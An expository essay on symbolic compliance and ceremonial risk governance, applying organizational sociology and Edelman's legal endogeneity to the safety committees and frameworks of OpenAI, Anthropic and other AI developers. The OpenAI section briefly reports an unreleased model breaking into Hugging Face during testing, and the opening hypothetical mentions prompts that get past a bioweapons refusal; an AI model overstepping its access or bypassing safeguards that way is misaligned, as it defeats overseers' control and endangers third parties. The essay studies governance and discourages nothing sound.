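# Symbolic compliance and ceremonial risk governance in AI companies

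## Formal structures, actual practice and the risk bodies of AI companies

Symbolic compliance means meeting a legal or social demand by having a structure, such as a committee, an officer or a written policy, without the conduct or result the demand was meant to produce. Two hypothetical AI companies have identical safety committees: five members each, the same charter, a meeting before every release and a written recommendation to the chief executive. Both committees receive a test report showing that users can use persuasive prompts to get past the new model's refusal to help with biological weapons. The first company delays the launch by six weeks while engineers repair the safeguard. At the second, the report arrives two days before an announced launch date. The committee records its concern in the minutes, and the company releases the model on schedule. A regulator or investor who asked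 for charters and organization charts would get the same documents from both companies.

Sociologists and legal scholars had terms for this difference long before AI companies existed. An organization's formal structure is the offices, committees, policies and procedures it has on paper. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt much of this structure to win legitimacy, which is outsiders' acceptance that an organization is proper and deserves support. A symbolic structure signals attention to a legal or social demand, whether or not it also has effects, so both committees in the example are symbolic structures. Governance is ceremonial when the decisions would have been the same without it, which critics call "governance theater". It is substantive when it changes decisions, including ones that require sacrifices, in the direction of its stated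 purpose.

That definition is hard to apply because it rests on a counterfactual. The number of vetoes a committee has issued is weak evidence by itself. Product teams may fix problems before they bring a model to the committee because they expect its questions, so a committee that has never refused a release may still be substantive. A long record of objections may also be ceremonial if the committee objects only to things that nobody minded changing.

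A formal structure can fail to serve its purpose in two ways. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, or carries it out so weakly that daily work does not change. For instance, a company might require tests before employees use a new model, but employees start using it before the tests are finished. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy as written, but it does little for the goal. They might run every required test on time, for example, but the tests measure something other than the danger. Stricter enforcement can get staff to follow a policy they ignore, but it does not fix a poorly designed test and may do harm by taking up the time of people who could have designed a better one.

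Ceremonial governance does not require fraud, which involves a knowing falsehood that somebody else relies on, such as a report of a test that nobody ran. The second company told no such falsehood, because its committee exists and met, and its minutes are accurate. Ceremonial governance also differs from incompetence, because a ceremonial committee may include first-rate experts whose advice has no effect on decisions, while an incompetent committee may greatly affect decisions, but for the worse.

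People who use the terms "ethics washing" and "safetywashing" accuse a company of displaying concern for ethics or safety in order to mislead. Calling governance ceremonial is a claim about its effects and leaves the motive open. A company can found a safety committee in earnest and see it become ceremonial as launch deadlines tighten, or it may set one up for show and find that the people it hired take the charter seriously. The distinction matters in practice to outsiders because executives' motives are hard to prove, but there is sometimes a record of how a decision was made.

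The large AI developers now have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how to test their most capable models for severe risks and how to respond to the results. Several also have a safety review body, a committee or officer that must assess or approve a model before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Their formal powers vary more than one would expect from their names.

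### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the review body closest to daily work is the Safety Advisory Group. Its procedure comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework tracks three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing means, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new means of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

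Staff run automated tests on each covered model and send the group the results in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse it. If a model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend others.

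The Safety Advisory Group mainly makes recommendations. Appendix B, the part of the framework on deployment governance, gives every final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It also accepts any residual risk and makes the go/no-go decision, and it can do so without the group's participation, since the appendix expressly rules out any ability to "filibuster". The group does have the final say on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, which matters because a model outside the framework goes through none of these steps. The board of directors may reverse Leadership's decision or order a different course.

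Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which did the technical work of assessing catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The board's specialist body is the Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and not to the company that the Foundation has controlled since a restructuring in October 2025. That company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose charter includes a public purpose. The Decoder listed the committee's members in 2024:

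- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee still had four members in November 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee the year before.

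On paper, this committee is far stronger than the advisory group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state did not object to the restructuring, sets out its powers. OpenAI agreed to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require mitigations, including halting a release, even when the model stays within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit it. Its chair may not be a director of the company but may observe all company board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors. On safety and security questions, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Kolter described the committee's power more mildly to Fortune, as an ability to "request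 delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

No executive can overrule the committee under these terms. The Foundation's board presumably could, since it granted the committee its authority by written consent in September 2024. The agreement requires the Foundation to notify the California Attorney General before making any material change to that authority, but not to get the Attorney General's approval. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, a condition that Delaware's Attorney General also secured (Delaware News, 2025).

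However, the two boards have largely the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, found in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only director who sat only on the Foundation's board. The agreement's one-year deadline for a second such director was then about a month away. Everyone else who might review a company decision for the Foundation also sits on the company's board. The group also noted that OpenAI had not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

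Appendix B, which predates all of this, gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and call for reports, but gives it no approval right and no express power to halt a release. The framework therefore understates the committee's formal authority, while the California agreement does not mention the advisory group.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, saying that the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier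 AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Appendix B is still the fullest public account of who decides.

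OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It creates no new review body. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors also oversee systemic risk. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for detail on deployment governance. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the document and presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", a looser term than approval. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

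Outside assessors are the newest addition. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on site to evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover publication and dispute resolution. The assessors provide evaluations, but Leadership still makes the go/no-go decision under Appendix B.

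### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one designated officer where OpenAI has an advisory group. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the post dates back to the first version, from 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic appointed co-founder Jared Kaplan to the post in October 2024.

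The officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, ensures that the work has enough resources, proposes amendments, and decides how to interpret the policy. The same person therefore interprets the rules, applies them and receives reports of possible violations, although the policy also provides other recipients for those reports.

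The main occasion for a decision is the Risk Report, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Because the approval is joint, the officer seems to have a veto, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the two. It also has no provision like the one in OpenAI's Appendix B that allows the board to reverse a decision, though Anthropic's directors could presumably do so anyway, as company directors ordinarily can.

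Anthropic's board and a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally learn of the decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The policy uses this term for cases where Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead largely because its own models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. Its conditions are different and include a public acknowledgment and safeguards that stay more protective than the rival's, but it does not require separate board approval.

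Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as five people without a financial stake in the company who would elect a growing share of its directors, in time a majority. By comparison, the trust has little influence over any single release. Under the present policy, it receives regular briefings. The chief executive and the officer initiate changes to the policy, and the board must consult the trust before making them. Since April 2026, the trust can also require an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust decides together with the board in the marginal-risk case, but on most matters it advises or is informed. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

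External reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They see a nearly unredacted report and judge both its reasoning and the redactions in the public version, but their findings are not binding. Unless the trust asks for a review, the policy requires one only when the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model would reach that threshold by replacing the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating AI progress.

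Two further mechanisms check whether Anthropic follows its own policy. Through one, staff can report possible noncompliance, either anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported, and to give the board quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. The channel only carries information past the people who run the policy, so it is useful mainly if those who receive the information are free to act on it.

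The other mechanism is a third-party review, which Anthropic commissions about once a year. The reviewer has no power over releases, and the policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review could catch policy–practice decoupling, such as a Risk Report issued without the internal criticism the policy requires. It would not cover means–ends decoupling, in which a company follows every step and still misjudges the danger.

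OpenAI and Anthropic place the strongest formal power to stop a release at different levels. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release, but the in-house safety group cannot delay one. At Anthropic, the officer inside the company can apparently withhold approval, while the outside trust has no general power to halt a model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides. Among them, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named the most bodies. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the response plan went to corporate bodies for approval when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. These included bodies such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led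 the AGI Safety Council in 2025, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The councils are internal, and Google's senior executives rank above them.

At Meta and Microsoft, executives decided whether to release a model after specialists advised them, subject to any decision by the board. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team then asked for more testing, required further mitigations or approved the release. Microsoft's framework of the same month gave the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or to their delegates. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made individual employees, called "risk owners", responsible for particular risks instead of providing for a review committee.

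## Why organizations adopt structures they do not use

The six developers described above give quite different people the power to stop a release, yet all six published a policy on severe risks. The obvious explanation is that such policies help control the risks. Sociologists of organizations have another explanation, which is that outsiders reward companies for having these policies. This explanation holds whether or not the policies work.

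### How the structure separates from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) developed this explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* because they doubted the standard account of bureaucracy, which held that organizations have rules, departments and reporting lines because complicated work needs coordination. That account implies that people mostly follow the rules, but researchers who studied real organizations kept finding that people often did not. Meyer and Rowan therefore looked for a reason why an organization would have a formal structure even if nobody used it to run the work.

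Meyer and Rowan found the reason in shared beliefs about what a proper organization looks like. Professions, laws, schools and public opinion spread these beliefs, such as the idea that a responsible employer has a safety department. Meyer and Rowan called them "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking results, though a myth in this sense may be true. An organization with the expected offices gains legitimacy, which brings easier credit, more committed staff and fewer awkward questions, and it avoids looking negligent. A building's owner, for instance, needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them. A company may also employ economists whose analyses nobody reads or believes, because the analyses reassure investors and let managers show after a failure that they had been prudent.

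Approved structures can interfere with an organization's work because they follow general rules, while the work consists of particular cases. A government-required curriculum, for example, may not suit a particular class. The structures can also add costs without any benefit, as when a bus company must run a route that hardly anyone rides. And because different outsiders promote different structures, an organization that tries to please them all ends up with structures that conflict. In schools, several levels of government and the individual teacher may all claim authority over what is taught.

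Meyer and Rowan considered four ways out and thought each of them only partial:

- The organization can refuse the approved structure, but then it loses support and may be unable to prove that it is efficient.
- It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, until people notice that it cannot deal with them.
- It can admit cynically that the structure does not fit the work, which destroys the legitimacy that the structure was there to provide.
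- It can promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is inadequate.

OpenAI's promise to rewrite its Preparedness Framework resembles the last course. But a company that took its framework seriously would also rewrite it once it was outdated, so the promise alone is not evidence that the framework is ceremonial.

The more stable solution is policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization keeps the formal structure but loosens its control over the work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not watch them closely. They also define goals by activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Staff work out the contradictions informally among themselves. The organization chart stays intact and includes the office that each outside group wanted.

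The gap between formal structure and practice goes unchallenged because people assume good faith. Colleagues suppose that the safety department is taking care of safety, overlook the occasional anomaly and spare each other embarrassment. An inspection would break that assumption by implying that somebody might be failing, and it might also expose the gap, so organizations inspect rarely or turn inspections into formalities. Meyer and Rowan argue that accreditors, trustees and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than relying on inspection. Courts often accept the structure too, but for different reasons.

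Meyer and Rowan expected unused structures to be more common where outsiders have trouble judging an organization's work. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so they can tell when a carmaker neglects its work. Schooling is harder to judge: "Legal action cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate." An AI company is in both positions. Users notice within days whether a model writes good code, but a year without a catastrophe could be due to excellent safeguards or to luck. If Meyer and Rowan are right, we would expect the same company to manage coding performance tightly and severe risk loosely, even if its executives care about both.

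### Why the structures look alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organizations in the same field become similar. Coercive pressure comes from the organizations that others depend on and from the expectations of the surrounding society (definition quoted by CPCRN, a cancer-prevention research network). Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy their peers, especially when they cannot tell what success requires. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members define how to do the work properly.

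Each of the three pressures could produce near-identical AI safety frameworks. Coercion is the simplest case. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy Californian and European rules, and any developer subject to the same rules will probably write a similar document. A large customer or investor can exert similar pressure without a law.

Copying is attractive because nobody knows how much testing is enough for a model more capable than any before it. A company without its own answer can borrow a respected rival's risk categories and thresholds. If something goes wrong, it can at least say it did what the leading companies did. Professional norms could also lead the specialists who write the frameworks to make them similar. If these specialists read the same papers and move between the same companies and outside evaluators, they will bring the same vocabulary to each job, sincerely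 believing that this is how competent work is done.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on the article of that name, Powell (2023) begins his summary by saying that fierce competition on performance also makes organizations alike, and that the three pressures are meant to explain similarity in fields without such competition. AI developers compete fiercely, but mainly on capability and price. Few customers are likely to choose a model for the quality of its safety framework, so competition does little to weed out bad frameworks.

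Resemblance between companies doesn't show that their structures are empty, because two companies may adopt the same test in response to the same danger. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated similarity as a cause of a practice's spread, when DiMaggio and Powell had meant it as a result. An explanation of why AI companies adopted frameworks therefore needs to show which pressure led them to do so, not just that companies in a field become similar.

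Meyer and Rowan predict that organizations will have similar formal structures but vary much more in what people do. The AI developers differ even in their written policies, which use the same terms, such as thresholds and safeguards, but don't agree on who may stop a release. Copying could produce this pattern, because borrowing terms is easier for a company than granting a veto. Honest disagreement about who should decide would also produce it.

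### Plans announced and not carried out

To demonstrate decoupling, a researcher needs a policy that companies adopt publicly and whose execution can be checked afterwards. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac found two such policies in corporate finance.

A company can adopt a long-term incentive plan, which ties part of a chief executive's pay to the company's results over several years, and then award little or nothing under it. Shareholders like such plans because they are supposed to keep executives from running the company for their own benefit. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, compared adoption with use and found the gap especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use the plans for their stated purpose,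 while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. This fits the idea that companies adopt a practice at first because it solves a problem, and later because not having it looks bad.

*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used data on more than 400 corporations over ten years to test whether investors welcomed the adoption of an incentive plan even if the company never put it into effect. It found that symbolic action could bring a significant positive reaction from stockholders and could also deter other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

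If enough boards use the plans they announce, investors can reasonably bid up the shares on the day of the announcement, when they cannot yet know whether a particular board will. The effect on other reforms is more serious. An unused plan can be worse than no plan, because it relieves pressure that might otherwise have led to real reform.

The other policy was the share repurchase program. A company announces that it intends to buy back its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders, but the announcement does not usually oblige it to buy any. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined such programs over six years. Companies were more likely to leave a program unexecuted when top executives had enough power over the board to resist outside pressure. They were also more likely to do so when powerful people had learned, through experience or social connections,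 that a company could adopt a policy without carrying it out.

Outsiders can change how they reward a policy even when the policy stays the same. Zajac and Westphal found that investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, according to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008). The change coincided with a shift in shared beliefs about good corporate practice. That fits Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy, although timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

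An equivalent study of AI safety committees would be much harder. A company's accounts show whether it bought the shares, but measuring a committee's effect requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which no document records.

### Faking and muddling through

Westphal and Zajac's results suggest that powerful executives decouple on purpose. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) tested whether decoupling is always deliberate. They studied the social-responsibility policies of 17 multinationals in seven industries. Within each industry, they matched firms of similar size and geographic reach in groups of two or three, each with at least one firm that carried out its policies and one that did so poorly. On paper the firms were nearly indistinguishable. All 17 had an ethics code and reported on their social and environmental performance, and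 16 belonged to the UN Global Compact, whose members monitor their own compliance.

The researchers held 359 interviews between late 2005 and early 2007, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives. They then scored each firm on four conditions:

- how easily firms in its industry could hide what they did
- how far outsiders agreed on what they wanted from the industry
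- whether executives saw the policy mainly as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risks and costs
- how far executives agreed with each other about the firm's responsibilities

Eleven of the firms fitted one of four combinations.

| What the firm did | Conditions that went with it | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Faked it | Practice easy to hide; policy seen mainly as reducing risk; executives disagree | 3 |
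| Muddled through | Practice hard to hide; outsiders disagree; executives disagree | 3 |
| Carried out the policy for business reasons | Practice easy to hide; policy seen as an opportunity; executives disagree | 2 |
| Carried out the policy from shared conviction | Outsiders disagree; executives agree | 3 |

The companies that faked their policies had put their social-responsibility staff under communications or corporate relations. At one of them, a mining company, the executive in charge of compliance wanted colleagues to pay more attention to safety, but found such concerns "out of scope" because the bottom line was strictly financial. Ease of hiding did not alone determine which companies faked their policies. Two food and drink companies scored the same on that and two other conditions, but one faked its policy and the other carried it out. They differed on the fourth condition, which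 was whether executives saw anything to gain from the policy.

At the firms that muddled through, practice departed from policy because regional and business units read the policy in their own ways or never learned how to apply it, and because outsiders who wanted different things gave them no clear direction. A campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China said even headquarters staff lacked information about conditions there. Local managers might have departed from the policy deliberately, but headquarters had not planned this or set out to deceive anyone.

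These results come from a few firms at one point in time, so they cannot establish causation. By the researchers' measure of coverage, the two routes to decoupling account for only 0.58 of it on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence of intent also comes partly from outsiders who already distrusted the firms. Still, faking and muddling call for different remedies. Disclosure makes faking harder, but it does little for an AI company whose research, product and security teams each understand the safety framework differently. Agreement among executives is not enough either. The managers of one mining or oil company in the sample were united, but they took a narrow view of the company's responsibilities and put few resources into them. Crilly and colleagues also warned that aggressive campaigning may lead executives to think only about reducing risk to the firm, and so to obey only the letter of the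 rules.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

The nearest thing to a study of this kind inside AI development is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. It predates the first versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, and the interviewees worked largely on fairness and similar harms rather than catastrophic risk.

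Most ethics staff met little hostility. Engineers and product managers agreed that ethics was important and said they would be happy to help. But product managers controlled the time and the money, and executives had set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after training the model, when any serious recommendation meant a delay. One former engineer said no vice president had an incentive to back the ethics team against somebody else's launch.

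Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, so ethics staff had to prove in numbers that a safeguard was worth what it cost. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement was asked to show that inaction would lose more money than intervention, but never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

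The staff had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. People who spoke up took a risk, and interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups. One man left his company because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection.

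A director outside the ethics team most clearly illustrated Meyer and Rowan's assumed good faith. He had never consulted his company's fairness staff and said that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team there. Only one of the six who answered had heard of one.

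The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. The sample may therefore lean toward the disaffected or miss those with the most to tell. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive products, and they usually thought well of these requirements. The frontier frameworks made such formal review much more common, so the finding that ethics staff had no formal process may no longer apply. However, companies with written frameworks still have launch dates and revenue targets.

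### Cynicism, testability and the uses of slack

The theory does not require organizations to be cynical. Meyer and Rowan argued that people's confidence in a ceremonial structure is "in no way fraudulent", and that those who believe in the organization often work harder behind the scenes to make things come out right. Their version does require outsiders who prefer not to look closely. The muddling firms in Crilly and colleagues' study drifted away from their policies even without such outsiders. Westphal and Zajac's results, however, are compatible with a large role for self-interest.

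The theory may be hard to disprove. A careless user can call every structure a myth, then describe it as decoupled if staff ignore it and recoupled if they follow it, so that no evidence would count against the theory. It is especially hard to test Meyer and Rowan's claim that organizations that depend on legitimacy avoid inspection or make it ceremonial. OpenAI's decision to let four outside organizations work on site looks like evidence against this claim, but a defender could reply that the assessments are ceremonial. To make the claim testable, the defender would have to say beforehand what a genuine inspection would involve, such as assessors publishing a finding that the company wanted to withhold.

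Other parts of the theory made predictions that could have proved wrong. Two held up: late adopters of incentive plans used them less faithfully than early adopters, and investors responded to the announcements. A stronger version, in which outside pressure alone determines decoupling, failed because Crilly and colleagues' matched firms behaved differently from one another. The remaining, weaker claim is that rewards for appearance make decoupling likely where results are hard to see, and that power and agreement inside the company affect whether it happens.

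Loose coupling can also do some good. Meyer and Rowan took no position on its overall effects, but their examples include rules that a good professional should sometimes break, such as a standard treatment that makes little sense for a particular patient. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who skips an obsolete test to run a better one is serving the framework's purpose. Several of the AI ethics staff wanted regulation but feared rules that would fit some platforms badly, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic data. Strictly enforcing such rules leads to means–ends decoupling, which Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, considered more prevalent at the time than policy–practice decoupling.

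Leaving slack between formal rules and actual practice is defensible only if people use it to protect good ethics work from bad rules. At the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, it did little of that and mostly protected product launches from the ethics staff. An outsider cannot tell from the record whether a researcher replaced a useless test or a manager dropped an inconvenient one. A company could keep the useful freedom by letting staff waive a test openly, with written reasons that someone outside the product team reads.

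## How courts and regulators come to accept the structure as compliance

Lawsuits are harder for an organization to avoid than most inspections. When employees sue for discrimination, their lawyers can demand records, question managers under oath and show a judge what the complaints office did with earlier complaints. This evidence could reveal that a compliance structure is ceremonial. Yet Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that American courts in employment cases often learned from employers what compliance looked like. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates come to determine what the law means.

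### From an ambiguous law to an accepted defense

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) gives the fullest version of the account, which starts with an ambiguous law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not define discrimination. Krieger, Best and Edelman note in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that none of the employment discrimination statutes explicitly required any particular office or procedure. Employers who wanted to stay out of court therefore had to guess what a judge would accept.

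Personnel managers, consultants and employment lawyers guessed at what the law required. Dobbin writes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), a review of Edelman's book, that executives understood little of the law, which let human resources staff exaggerate the legal danger to win approval for compliance measures. The staff may have been sincere, since a personnel manager could recommend these measures both out of belief in fair procedures and out of a wish for a bigger department. In a 1999 study, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel professionals promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits, and that courts later accepted this view.

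The recommended structures then spread. Grievance procedures, which let employees contest a manager's decision before somebody else in the company, had mainly existed in unionized workplaces. Edelman (1990) argued in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that employers responded by extending these procedures to nonunion staff. Employers were more exposed to this pressure if they were large, were close to the public sphere or had a separate personnel department. This pattern is consistent with the most closely watched employers seeking legitimacy, although large employers may also have adopted the procedures because they had more grievances to settle.

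The managers who run these structures tend to turn legal ideals into management goals, which Edelman called the managerialization of law. Krieger and colleagues describe how managers recast racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication, and how "diversity" came to include styles of dress as well as race. If a woman complains that her supervisor promotes only men, the grievance procedure may lead to a mediated conversation about how the two of them communicate. The conversation might help, but nobody will have decided whether the supervisor broke the law.

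If the woman then consults a lawyer, the procedure becomes part of the dispute. Her employer can point to it as a sign of good faith or, if she never used it, say that she passed up the chance to have the problem fixed. According to Dobbin's summary of Edelman's data, plaintiffs' lawyers often advise clients to drop their suits at this point. Many employees have good reason to avoid the procedure, since nearly half of those who complain say their employer retaliated. Employers are also in court repeatedly, so they can settle the cases they would probably lose and fight the ones likely to produce a useful precedent.

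The last stage is deference, in which a court treats the presence of a structure as evidence of compliance without asking whether it works. Dobbin describes how judges first mentioned grievance procedures now and then, later called them relevant, and eventually accepted them as a defense. The professionals' advice, which had little basis in law when they first gave it, was now correct, and the next employer had a sounder reason to adopt the same structure.

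The theory gives regulators a rather small part in this sequence. *Beyond Endogeneity* disputes this, arguing that firms and regulators construct the meaning of open-ended rules together. If regulators can push back while a rule's meaning is still unsettled, an ambiguous law does not have to end in deference.

### What federal judges wrote

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The researchers put some 51,000 district and circuit court opinions in chronological order and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each sampled opinion and looked for 45 types of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans. They recorded whether the judge mentioned a structure, whether the judge thought it relevant to the question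 of discrimination, and whether the judge deferred to it.

The coders counted an opinion as deferential if the judge inferred nondiscrimination from a structure without considering whether it was adequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court faulted a dismissed man for not using the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted that the hospital had carried out a general reduction in staff, even though the hospital had dismissed no one else.

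Krieger and colleagues also counted opinions in which the judge called a structure adequate while reciting facts that clearly showed otherwise, and opinions in which the judge admitted the defects but relied on the structure anyway. They illustrate the second kind with *Leopold v. Baccarat*, decided in 2000, just after the sample ends. The employer's harassment policy told the plaintiff to report to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and it did not promise to protect her from retaliation. Federal guidelines called for both a way to bypass the harasser and a promise of protection. The judge dismissed the guidelines as nonbinding and ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

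Deference became more common over the period. District courts deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, the coders found no deference before 1980 but found it in almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on something Edelman and colleagues call unobservable, chiefly an employer's intent. Judges deferred more often in cases of intentional unequal treatment, where intent decides the matter, than in hostile work environment cases, even though Supreme Court doctrine made complaint procedures directly relevant only to the latter.

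These figures could overstate how credulous judges were. Courts mostly rule on the arguments the parties make, so a judge may have said nothing about a procedure's quality because the employee's lawyer never challenged it. That would still fit Edelman's theory, in which plaintiffs' lawyers also come to accept the structures, but the remedy would then lie partly with the lawyers. The coding also tends to understate deference, because it excluded an opinion from the deferential group if the judge looked even minimally at a structure's adequacy.

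In the same sample, Krieger and colleagues found that employees won at least a partial victory in 43 percent of the opinions. Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds of such a victory, which would lower an employee's chance from 43 percent to about 20 percent. The drop was only slightly larger when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. Because judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved, deference probably had the larger total effect.

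The association was stronger among liberal judges, so conservative judges looking for an excuse to rule against employees do not explain it. The estimates imply that each structure cut the employee's odds of winning by about 80 percent before a fairly liberal judge and by about half before a fairly conservative one. Liberal judges generally favored employees more, but they may also have been more impressed by anything resembling due process.

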